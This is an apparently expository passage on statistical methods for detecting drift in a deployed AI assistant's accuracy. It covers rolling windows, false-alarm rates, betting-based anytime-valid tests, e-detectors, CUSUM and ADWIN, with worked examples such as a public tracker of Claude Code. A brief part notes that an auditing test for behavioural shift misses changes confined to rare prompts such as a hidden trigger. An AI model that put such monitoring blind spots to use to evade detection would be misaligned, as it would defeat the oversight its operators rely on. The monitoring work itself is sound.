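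This overlap makes a chart of a rolling average look much steadier than the measurements behind it. In the example, the 7-day average typically moves by 0.4 points from one day to the next, while the averages for two separate weeks typically differ by 1.1 points even when nothing has changed. The chart can drift downwards for several days by chance, and people easily mistake that for a trend.

Because consecutive rolling windows share most of their days, five daily readings in a row below the alarm line are much weaker evidence than five independent samples below it. One sample that is low by chance can keep the average low for a week. The overlap also makes at least one false alarm less likely over seven daily readings than over seven independent samples. An operator checking whether this week was worse than last week should compare two windows that share no days.

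### Brief faults and old bad days

A fault that lasts $f$ days and reduces accuracy by $d$ points lowers the average over a longer window of $w$ days by at most $df/w$ points, because the window also includes good days. A one-day fall of 20 points lowers the 7-day average by 2.9 points, enough to cross the alarm line, but lowers the 28-day average by only 0.7.

The next table gives the smallest fall in accuracy, in percentage points, that brings the expected average down to its alarm line, which is three standard errors below 90%.

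| Window | Fault lasts 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | 28 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 7 days | 16.8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 28 days | 33.7 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The best window depends on how long the fault lasts. The one-day window needs the smallest fall if the fault lasts a day, the 7-day window if it lasts three days or a week, and the 28-day window if it lasts a month.

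Real faults can be short enough for dilution to matter. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice from Anthropic about a faulty update to the software that serves its models. The update lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours in late August 2025, which is about a third of a 7-day window and 8% of a 28-day one. For an operator with 200 graded answers a day, overall accuracy during the fault would have had to fall by about 7 points for the 7-day average to reach its alert threshold, and by about 14 points for the 28-day average. If the fault had affected one request in five, accuracy on those requests would have had to fall by about 36 points for even the 7-day average to reach its threshold.

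A monitor can use two time scales at once. AI Stupid Level, a website that tracks commercial models, runs two fixed probes on Claude Opus 5 every hour and tests the results against the previous week's to detect a sudden collapse. To detect slower declines, it tests the daily results with a method related to CUSUM, a running sum of evidence for a change.

A bad day has a further effect when it leaves the window. Subtracting yesterday's rolling average from today's cancels all the days they share:

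$$R_t - R_{t-1} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-w}}{w}$$

The daily change in a rolling average depends as much on the day that leaves the window as on the day that enters. Suppose accuracy is 90% every day except March 3, when a fault lowers it to 70%. The 7-day average drops to 87.1% on March 3 and stays there through March 9. On March 10 it returns to 90%, although the assistant recovered six days earlier. An operator who changed the prompt on March 9 might credit that change for the improvement. A very good day can cause the opposite mistake, since the average falls when that day leaves the window. A chart of the daily readings beside the rolling average makes both cases easy to recognise.

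An exponentially weighted average has no such jump. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the same bad day lowers the average by 5 points at once, and the effect shrinks by a quarter each day. After a week, about 0.7 points remain.

### MarginLab's tracker

MarginLab runs a public tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that reports daily, weekly and monthly results. It started the tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem on degraded quality. The forum user qwesr123, in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, quotes the tracker's description, where MarginLab says it is not affiliated with frontier model developers. MarginLab always tests the latest release of Claude Code with the model it considers state of the art. The tracker therefore measures the whole product, including the harness, the program that gives the model its instructions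 and tools and carries out its commands.

MarginLab gives Claude Code about 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems based on real changes to software projects, and records the share it resolves. An agent resolves a task only if its code passes new tests for the fix or feature and still passes all the old tests, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

In January 2026, when the model was Claude Opus 4.5, the tracker's baseline was 58%. One day's result was 50%, and the monthly result was 54% over 655 runs. MarginLab reported the 8-point daily drop as not significant and the 4-point monthly drop as significant, which is possible because the monthly figure comes from 13 times as many runs.

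The daily result has little statistical power. On 50 tasks, a fall from 58% to 50% means 25 successes instead of 29, and the standard error is 7 points. MarginLab's threshold for significance was 14 points. If the true rate had dropped to 50%, a single day's test would have detected it only about a quarter of the time. The daily figure is therefore no use for detecting small changes, though it would probably show a collapse of 25 or 30 points. In the Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, the user goldenarm called a threshold like MarginLab's meaningless, which is too harsh.

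### Was the monthly fall significant?

The claim about the monthly fall holds if the 58% rate is known exactly. The standard error for 655 independent runs is then 1.9 points, so a 4-point fall is 2.1 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

But the baseline is also an estimate, with its own sampling error, unless it comes from a very large sample. If it also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points. The fall would then be only 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce such a gap about 14% of the time. For the fall to stay significant at the 5% level, the baseline would need about 6,500 runs, or 130 days of testing at 50 tasks a day. The tracker's chart began on January 8, so MarginLab is unlikely to have had that many.

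The thresholds in a later version of the tracker suggest that MarginLab continued to treat the baseline as exact. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a significant change required 13.8 points on 50 runs, 4.8 on 350 and 2.3 on 1,400. For 50 runs at a pass rate near 50%, the formula with an exact baseline gives 13.9 points, whereas two separate samples of 50 would require nearly 20. (The other two thresholds are slightly lower than even the exact-baseline formula gives, which is 5.2 and 2.6 points.)

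Repeating the same tasks also changes the error, possibly in MarginLab's favour. If the agent attempts the same 50 tasks every day, only prediction noise (variation between attempts at the same task) affects the comparison, as with any probe set. Suppose the agent always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 18 half the time. Its average is 58%, but its daily results have a standard error of 4.2 points instead of 7. Over 655 runs, the standard error is 1.2 points. If the baseline has the same error, from 655 runs on the same tasks, a 4-point fall is 2.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

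That calculation assumes that results from different tasks on the same day are independent. They may not be, because all of a day's runs share one release of Claude Code and similar conditions on Anthropic's servers. If the agent's true pass rate also varied by 4 points from day to day, the fall would be only 1.8 standard errors and no longer significant. A longer series of daily results would show how large this variation is, and results for each task would show how much the repeated tasks help.

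Repeating the tasks does not reduce data noise, the error from the choice of tasks. In the example with 20, 12 and 18 tasks, data noise leaves a standard error of 5.5 points on the agent's pass rate for programming tasks of this kind. The tracker therefore measures whether Claude Code has got worse at these 50 tasks more reliably than it measures how good Claude Code is.

Together, the January figures are modest evidence of a decline. They justify a closer look at the product but don't establish that its performance had fallen by 4 points.

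### The harness fault

Thariq, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, responded to the report by acknowledging a harness fault that the team had introduced on January 26 and rolled back on January 28. He did not say how much the fault had affected performance.

The fault may have contributed to the monthly fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, and the rest would be due to another cause or to chance. Two or three days of testing supply 100 to 150 of the 655 runs. For those runs alone to lower the monthly figure by 4 points, the pass rate on the affected days would have had to fall by 17 to 26 points. If it fell by 8 points, as in the one-day result, the fault would account for 1.2 to 1.8 points of the monthly fall. A single day's result is too noisy to settle the question, and the monthly total does not show when the failures occurred.

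Even a clear fall in the tracker's pass rate would not show that the model had changed. Another participant in the discussion, turnsout, suspected that subtle changes to Claude Code's prompts and tools were entirely responsible. Running the same tasks with an older release of Claude Code and the current model would help separate the two explanations.

### The price of a narrower threshold

MarginLab's developer estimated that running the 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, or $2 to $3 per task, but MarginLab used a $200-a-month subscription instead. The developer agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful, but said that the weekly figures were more sensitive and that larger samples would be expensive.

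Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, recommended in the discussion running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would reduce the daily threshold from 14 points to about 2, if the runs were independent. It would also take 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 at the developer's prices.

A longer window also lowers the threshold without extra runs, but it delays detection. MarginLab could halve the threshold from 14 points to 7 by running 200 tasks a day, at $400 to $600, or by combining four days of results at the present cost. With the current 50 tasks a day and a baseline known exactly, a lasting 8-point fall would bring the expected 7-day average to its threshold after about 4.5 days and the expected 28-day average to its threshold after about 9. A lasting 4-point fall would never bring the expected 7-day average to its threshold, and would take 18 days to do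 so with the 28-day window.

Press also warned that overloaded servers could cause much of the variation in scores. Davidzheng, another participant, replied that the tracker ought to measure this kind of degradation. Davidzheng is right from a user's perspective, because failures during busy hours affect users too. But one run a day samples server conditions only at the time of the run. Spreading the same 50 tasks across the day would cover more conditions at no extra cost.

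Long windows are also awkward when models change often. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, an average of about 7 points a month. When MarginLab moves to a new model, a 28-day window mixes old and new results, so the new model's better scores could hide a fault in the harness. It is safer to restart the window at each switch and accept a wider threshold until it fills. After five days at 50 tasks a day, that threshold is still about 6 points.

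## Repeated checks and false alarms

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed. That figure applies to a single test. An operator who tests a fresh sample every day takes a new 5% chance each time, and after $m$ independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^m$$

The chance of at least one false alarm is 30% after a week, 79% after thirty days and 99% after ninety. Even if the assistant in the running example stays at 90% accuracy all month, its operator will probably have a false alarm to investigate.

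When each check retests all the data collected so far instead of a fresh daily sample, the chance of a false alarm still grows, but more slowly. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that with most standard tests, someone who keeps adding data and checking for significance is certain to find it eventually, even if there is no effect. In simulations from *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a work on website experiments, the false alarm rate after 10,000 observations was more than double the nominal 5%, even under a rule that ignored significant results until the sample seemed large enough.

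A rolling window falls between these two cases. Because its successive averages overlap, false alarms come in clusters. If the operator tests a 7-day average at the 5% level on thirty consecutive days, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 45%. With a 28-day average, it is roughly 25%. The risk is lower than with independent samples, but it keeps growing as new data enter the window. The thirty 7-day windows include five that share no days, and the chance of at least one false alarm among those five alone is 23%.

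Checking more often than once a day raises the risk of false alarms further. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports tests of a rolling-window rule at the 5% level, rerun after every observation, on two public datasets. With no drift present, the rule raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. When there was a real change, some of the rule's apparent detections came before it.

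### Average run length

For a system that may run for years, it is more useful to ask how often false alarms occur than whether one will ever occur. The average run length is the mean time until a rule raises an alarm when no change ever takes place. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[N]$$

where $N$ is the time of the alarm and the subscript means that the change never comes. For independent daily tests with a false-alarm probability of $p$, it is $1/p$ days, so a daily 5% test has an average run length of 20 days.

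A single error rate makes sense only if the monitoring has an end date. Any rule that judges each day's sample separately will eventually raise a false alarm, so over an unlimited period the error rate is 100% whether false alarms come every three weeks or every three years. The average run length, meaning here the average time between false alarms, distinguishes these two cases, and the operator can use it to estimate how much work to expect. An operator willing to investigate four false alarms a year needs an average run length of about three months. If the operator monitors three behaviours separately, each with an average run length of a year, a false alarm will come about every four months.

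The average run length is the mean wait before a false alarm, so individual waits can be much shorter. With daily tests and an average run length of 365 days, the chance of a false alarm is 8% in the first thirty days and 63% in the first year.

### Stricter thresholds and error budgets

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. The rule in the running example triggers an alarm when at least 29 of 200 graded answers are wrong. Even if the assistant hasn't changed, this produces a false alarm in more than half of all 30-day periods. Raising the threshold to 34 wrong answers cuts that share to about 5% and increases the average run length to about 650 days.

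The drawback is that real changes take longer to detect. If accuracy falls to 85%, the chance of an alarm on any one day drops from 61% to 24%, and the average delay rises from under two days to about four. If accuracy falls only to 88%, the average delay rises from about six days to about six weeks.

An error budget suits monitoring with a planned end, such as a 30-day trial of a new model version. The operator fixes the total chance of a false alarm, say at 5%, and divides it among the planned checks. With five checks, each could use a 1% test. If the checks use accumulating data, their results are correlated, and accounting for this correlation allows nearly 1.6% per check for the same total.

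*Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance* (2024) proposes stopping only after the result has been significant at a fixed share of all planned checks, so the threshold for each check does not have to shrink as the number of checks grows. If each check has a false-alarm probability of $p$, on average a share $p$ of checks will be falsely significant, so the chance that this share reaches $f$ is at most $p/f$. Suppose the operator plans 480 hourly checks over 20 days, wants an overall false-alarm probability of at most 5%, and requires significance at 5% of the checks, or 24. Each check can then use a threshold of 0.25%, whereas dividing the 5% equally among the checks would leave about 0.01% for each. The drawback is that an alarm needs 24 significant checks, which is a day's worth of hourly evidence.

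These methods work less well when nobody knows how many checks there will be. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) consider splitting a false-alarm budget across unlimited checks, with check number $i$ receiving a share proportional to $1/i^2$. The shares add up to the whole budget, but if that budget is 5%, the hundredth check is allowed a false-alarm probability of only about 3 in a million. They found that this correction produced much wider error margins than a method designed for continuous checking, because it doesn't account for successive tests using mostly the same data.

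### Betting against the baseline

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the operator looks at the data. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before the grader marks each answer, the gambler places a bet that leaves wealth unchanged on average if the claim is true. The result of the bet multiplies the gambler's wealth. The operator raises an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. For $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is 20.

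In the running example, the claim is that 10% of answers are wrong. Suppose the gambler suspects that the true figure is 20%. The gambler can use the ratio of the two probabilities as the multiplier:

- a wrong answer multiplies wealth by $0.2/0.1 = 2$
- a right answer multiplies wealth by $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.889$

If the claim is true, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.889 = 1$, so the bet is fair. Here is a short sequence with an unusually large number of wrong answers:

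| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Wealth | 0.89 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 4.99 | 9.99 | 8.88 | 17.76 | 15.78 | 31.57 |

Wealth passes 20 at the twelfth answer, and the operator raises an alarm.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a result from 1939. If the claim is true, then

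$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

where $W_t$ is the wealth after $t$ answers. The reasoning is short. No strategy for deciding when to stop can make a series of fair bets profitable on average. If wealth had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler could stop at that point and walk away with an average of more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, which would be a profit. So the chance is at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every answer for years.

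The size of the bet determines how quickly the test detects a change. If 15% of answers are wrong from the first day of the test, a gambler who bets on 15% needs about 250 answers to reach 20, or a little over a day of grading. A gambler who bets on 20% needs nearly 800. If only 12% are wrong, the gambler who bets on 15% loses money on average. As Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) explain in *E-valuator*, the ratio of the true probabilities to those under the claim makes wealth grow fastest, but nobody knows the true probabilities in advance. An operator can split the initial wealth among several bets, since an average of fair bets is also fair. (Sadhuka and colleagues use the method within a single task, to decide after each step whether an AI agent is heading for failure. Their guarantee covers one run of the agent, not months of deployment.)

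The bets must be fair given everything that has happened so far. If failures cluster, or if the true baseline error rate is 11% instead of the assumed 10%, wealth can grow even though the assistant hasn't changed. A supposedly stable reference period may also give a poor baseline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), conversations intended as no-drift examples declined in quality from the first turn. For one measure of quality, most set-ups had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

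### Running the original model beside the current one

An operator who has kept the original model can do without a baseline figure. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, send each prompt to both the original and the current model. A scoring program rates both replies, for instance for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. For one pair of scores, $b$ from the original and $b'$ from the current model, the multiplier is

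$$1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on earlier batches to learn which scores distinguish the two models. If the models behave identically, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average and the bet is fair. The network must not train on a batch before the bet on that batch is placed, since the bet would then depend on the outcome. As with a probe set, a change in what users ask cannot by itself cause a false alarm.

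Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-1.1-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct on unsafe replies to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. They compared each version with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time even for the Llama3 versions closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, for versions that had changed more.

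The false-positive test compared each original model with itself, using up to 4,000 prompts and 24 repetitions. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models. With 24 repetitions, a rate below 5% means at most one false positive, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. The mathematical proof therefore supports the 5% limit better than the experiment does.

A second version of the test ignores changes smaller than a chosen tolerance. The operator divides each multiplier by $e^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable distance between the two sets of scores. One model's change was within the tolerance, but it still triggered 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two of the settings. Richter and colleagues put the probability of such a result at no more than 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate, and the chance of three or more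 is 11.6%. The result could plausibly be due to chance, though an error in estimating the distance could also have caused it.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning was designed to make them worse, so the sample sizes may not apply to a provider's routine update of a much larger model. The test also needs continued access to the original model, which a customer loses when the provider retires it. Richter and colleagues point out that the test is not designed to find a change confined to a few rare prompts, such as a hidden trigger.

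### Testing for harm with few human grades

The basic version of that test responds to any change in the scores, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas test only for harmful changes. Their measure is the running risk, the average expected loss since launch:

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_i$ is the probability of a wrong answer at time $i$. The operator calculates an upper limit for the baseline risk from a fixed set of graded examples, and a lower limit for the running risk that holds at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set level, even if the risk drifts gradually, and allows for error in the baseline.

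In one experiment, a network trained to read clean handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones, and a loss of accuracy counted as harmful if it exceeded 10 percentage points. Of the distortions tested, only displacing the digits consistently caused a harmful loss, although it looked like the mildest to a human reader. An alarm for any change in the images would have led to unnecessary work.

The method needs correct labels, which are expensive when people grade the answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the uncertainty by adding many automatic grades to a few human ones. Suppose an automatic grader marks 12% of 3,000 answers wrong. On another 200 answers, it marks 13% wrong and human graders mark 10% wrong. The automatic grader is too strict by about 3 points, so the combined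 estimate is 9%. The human grades correct the automatic grader's bias, and the large automatic sample reduces random error. If the automatic grader is poor, the operator can give its grades less weight, and Zhang and colleagues adjust that weight from recent data.

The test used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered one human-graded question and 15 automatically graded ones at each step. Harder questions were introduced from step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human grades alone. This shortened the delay by 12%, a modest gain for adding 15 automatic grades per step. The quality of the automatic grader mattered more. With the weakest of five graders, the alarm came at step 509 on average, and with GPT-4.1, the strongest, at step 450.

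False alarms stayed below the target in the simulations. But the default settings allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a 5% limit would make the delays longer.

### When the change comes late

All the tests described so far that accumulate evidence from launch can respond slowly to a late change, because a long period of good performance offsets the recent errors. Suppose the assistant's accuracy is 90% for a year and then falls to 85%, and the operator tolerates a 2-point rise in the running risk. After $k$ days at the lower accuracy, the running risk has risen by $5k/(365+k)$ points, so it takes 243 days to pass the tolerance, even if the operator measures it perfectly. If accuracy had fallen after 30 days instead, it would have taken 20 days. Zhang and colleagues chose the running risk because they wanted to detect persistent decline, but after a late decline it understates the risk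 to people who use the assistant now.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a simulation that accompanies the monitoring library glide, shows this delay on a smaller scale. A chatbot's hallucination rate is 28% for 15 weeks, then climbs steadily to 63% over the next 30 weeks. The alarm limit is 30%. Separate weekly tests raise their first alarm in week 10, before the rate has changed. The anytime-valid monitor raises its alarm in week 38, when the weekly rate is about 55%, even though it is set to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm.

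The gambler has a similar problem, because betting on 15% wrong answers while the true rate is 10% loses a little on average with every answer. After a year of 200 answers a day, the gambler's wealth would typically be about $10^{-345}$. If the error rate then rose to 15%, it would take about 325 days to get back to 1. A gambler who reduced the bets after losing would do better, but would still start from a loss.

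Podkopaev and Ramdas describe Gary Lorden's 1971 method, in which the operator starts a separate test at every time step and raises an alarm as soon as any of them does. A test that started just before the change has no earlier losses to recover. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$ steps.

Shin and colleagues generalise this idea in what they call an e-detector. In one version, a new gambler arrives each day with a wealth of 1, and the operator adds up everyone's wealth. There is no need to track the gamblers separately, because the total follows a simple rule:

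$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1)$$

$M_n$ is the gamblers' total wealth after day $n$, with $M_0 = 0$, and $L_n$ is the product of the multipliers for that day's answers. The operator raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$. By day $n$, the gamblers have brought in $n$ units, and fair bets cannot increase the total on average. The average total at the time of the alarm is therefore no more than the average number of days until the alarm, which is the average run length. Since the total is at least $1/\alpha$ when the alarm is raised, the average run length must be at least $1/\alpha$ days. A second version keeps only the richest gambler's wealth and is a form of CUSUM.

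In the running example, an alarm threshold of 650 guarantees an average run length of at least 650 days, about the same as the rule that requires 34 wrong answers in one day. If the gamblers bet on the right error rate, the e-detector takes about three days to detect a fall in accuracy to 85%, compared with about four for the daily rule. For a fall to 88%, it takes about two weeks instead of six. These delays are the same whether the change comes in the first month or the third year. An operator who doesn't know which fall to expect can run one e-detector for each and average their totals. At worst, averaging halves the evidence from the better e-detector, which adds less than two days to the delay even for the smaller fall.

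Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores, with a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games. They assumed little about the scores except that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

An e-detector does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so its $\alpha$ is not a 5% error rate in the usual sense. Shin and colleagues show that an operator can limit that chance by giving later gamblers less initial wealth, so that the total given to all gamblers is at most 1. Late changes then take longer to detect. If the gambler who arrives on day $j$ starts with $1/(j(j+1))$, the one who arrives after a year has to multiply that wealth by about 2.7 million to reach 20. This would take about six days after a fall to 85%,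 and five weeks after a fall to 88%.

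## Detecting a change without fixing the window length in advance

The operator has to choose a rolling window's length before knowing how large a change will be. A short window shows large changes quickly but can miss small, lasting ones. A long window can register these, but it is slower to show large changes.

Some methods choose how far back to look based on the data. One keeps a running sum that restarts whenever the evidence for a change disappears. Another uses a window that grows while behaviour is stable and drops its old data when behaviour changes. The operator can also run windows of several lengths at once. Each of these approaches still has a setting that affects which changes it detects quickly.

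### CUSUM

The earliest control charts, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories, judge each measurement alone, as the daily alarm rule in the running example does. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that such charts can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, which uses earlier measurements as well as the current one.

After each graded answer, the operator asks how much likelier that grade would be if the error rate had risen to some chosen value than if it had stayed the same. The logarithm of this ratio goes into the sum:

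$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

Here $f_0(X_n)$ and $f_1(X_n)$ are the probabilities of grade $X_n$ before and after the change. The operator raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 13%.

- A wrong answer adds $\log(0.13/0.10) \approx 0.262$.
- A right answer subtracts about 0.034, because $\log(0.87/0.90) \approx -0.034$.

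These are the gambler's multipliers from the previous section, written as logarithms. A typical day before the change, with 20 wrong answers, lowers the sum by 0.86, or to zero if the sum is already below 0.86. A typical day after the change, with 26 wrong answers, raises it by 0.92, and a very bad day, with 33, raises it by 3.0.

Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a year of good performance does not delay the response to a later decline. The reset also makes CUSUM a kind of window. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that $W_n$ is the largest total over any stretch of answers that ends now:

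$$W_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n+1} \sum_{i=k}^{n} \log\frac{f_1(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)}$$

(The case $k = n+1$ is an empty stretch, which counts as zero.) CUSUM therefore covers every possible window length and uses the one with the strongest evidence, although the operator only has to store one number. After an alarm, the last time the sum was zero is an estimate of when the change began.

### How long CUSUM takes

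After the change, the average gain per answer is

$$I = 0.13 \times 0.2624 - 0.87 \times 0.0339 \approx 0.0046$$

This quantity, $I$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If the operator wants an average run length of at least $\gamma$ answers, a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is enough, and the average delay is roughly $\log\gamma / I$. At 200 graded answers a day, one false alarm a year means $\gamma = 73{,}000$. The threshold is then 11.2, and the average delay is about 2,400 answers, or 12 days.

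Comparing this delay directly with a rolling window's is unfair, because the rules don't raise false alarms equally often. The rolling window looks better because, with an alarm line three standard errors below 90%, the expected 7-day average crossed its line 5.6 days after the same fall, and the 28-day average took 11.2 days. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, state only that a threshold of $\log\gamma$ gives an average run length of at least $\gamma$. The true average in this example is far higher, at more than 200 years by a standard approximation.

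At a threshold of three standard errors, a one-day window raises a false alarm about once a year, a 7-day window about every two and a half years, and a 28-day window about every seven years. To compare the windows fairly, the operator must adjust each threshold until the false-alarm rates are equal. The next table makes this comparison approximately for a fall in accuracy to 87%, with thresholds set to give one false alarm a year.

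| Rule | Threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for 13% errors | 5.7 | 5.2 days |
| 7-day window | 2.6 standard errors | 4.9 days |
| 28-day window | 2.2 standard errors | 8.2 days |

The CUSUM figure is an average delay, while the window figures are the times at which the expected averages cross their thresholds, so small differences between them mean little. For this particular fall, CUSUM is about as quick as a 7-day window and about three days quicker than a 28-day window.

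### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

In 1971 Lorden also gave the first theory of the best possible detection rule. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, he considered all rules whose average run length is at least $\gamma$ and judged each by its worst-case average delay. In the worst case, the change comes at the least favourable time, after the least favourable data. For CUSUM, this is when the sum is at zero as the change begins, and the 5.2 days in the table was calculated from that starting point. For a rolling window, it is when the preceding days were unusually good, which keeps the average high until those days leave the window.

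Lorden proved that as $\gamma$ grows and false alarms become rarer, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the best possible one approaches 1. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, meaning that no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that this measure of delay is somewhat pessimistic. A rule with a longer worst-case delay may still do as well as CUSUM in ordinary conditions, as the 7-day window does here.

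Both proofs assume that the observations are independent, that the change is sudden, and that the operator knows the error rates before and after it. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody knows in advance how bad a fault will be. The next table shows how a wrong guess affects the detection delay. Each column is a CUSUM designed for a different error rate, with its threshold adjusted to give one false alarm a year. The entries are approximate average delays in days.

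| Actual error rate after the change | Designed for 11% | Designed for 13% | Designed for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 26 | 37 | 90 |
| 12% | 11 | 10 | 28 |
| 13% | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| 15% | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Instead of choosing a window length, the analyst now chooses an error rate to look for. A sum designed for 13% rises on average only if more than 11.4% of answers are wrong, so after an increase to 11%, the alarm goes off only when a cluster of wrong answers happens by chance. Choosing the wrong rate does limited harm, since the version designed for 13% detects every change in the table except the smallest within a day of the fastest of the three versions.

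*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows how to design a CUSUM when the operator knows only a range for the rate before the change and a range for the rate after it. The operator uses the pair of rates within those ranges that is hardest to tell apart. If the baseline is at most 10% and only a rise to 13% or more matters, that pair is 10% and 13%. The resulting rule protects against the worst combination of rates, but it detects a change more slowly than a CUSUM designed for the rate that actually occurs.

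A wrong baseline does more damage than a wrong guess about the fault. The first row of the table gives the time between false alarms when the assistant has always made errors 11% of the time but the operator assumes 10%. The version designed for 13% raises one every 37 days instead of once a year. Clustered failures also make false alarms more frequent, at about one a month if clustering doubles the variance of the error count.

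### Windows that adapt their own length

Adaptive windowing does not need a baseline figure. The best-known method is ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) describe its test in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, a survey and evaluation of methods that detect drift from a model's errors. The procedure is as follows:

1. Add the newest grade to the window.
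2. For every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, compare the error rates of the two parts.
3. If the rates differ by more than a threshold $\epsilon$ for any split, report a change and drop old data.

The threshold depends on the number of grades in each part, $n_0$ and $n_1$:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0 + n_1}$$

Here $|W|$ is the number of grades in the whole window and $\delta$ is a small probability that the operator chooses. (Khan and Sadaoui call $m$ the harmonic mean of the two lengths. It has to be half of the usual harmonic mean, as written here, for the guarantee to hold.)

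The guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent scores is likely to be from its true value. If the error rate has been constant throughout the window, the difference between the averages on the two sides of any given split exceeds its threshold with probability at most $\delta/(2|W|)$. There are fewer than $|W|$ splits, so the chance of a false alarm at one check is less than $\delta$. If the true rates on the two sides of a split differ by more than $2\epsilon$, the method detects the change with probability at least $1-\delta$.

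The guarantee applies to each check, so the number of false alarms still grows with time. An operator who checks once a day and accepts an average of one false alarm a year can set $\delta = 1/365$.

ADWIN responds quickly to large changes but slowly, or not at all, to small ones. Suppose the window contains a year of stable data and accuracy then falls from 90% to 70%. The expected difference passes the threshold in a little over a day. If accuracy falls to 87% instead, detection takes 60 days, compared with about five for CUSUM. A one-point fall never passes the threshold, because a year of old data is too little for this test to establish so small a difference.

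The delay is long partly because the threshold allows for the largest variance possible for right-or-wrong scores, 0.25, while the variance at a 10% error rate is only 0.09. A threshold based on the actual variance would bring the delay after the three-point fall to under a month. The method also has to allow for many splits, and it does not use the operator's knowledge of the baseline. Its actual false-alarm rate is therefore probably well below one a year, so comparing the 60 days with the 5 days is not fair either.

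In return, the operator gets a good estimate of the current error rate, which CUSUM does not provide. During a stable year, the window grows to 73,000 grades and the standard error of the average shrinks to 0.1 points. After a detected change, the average no longer includes most of the outdated grades.

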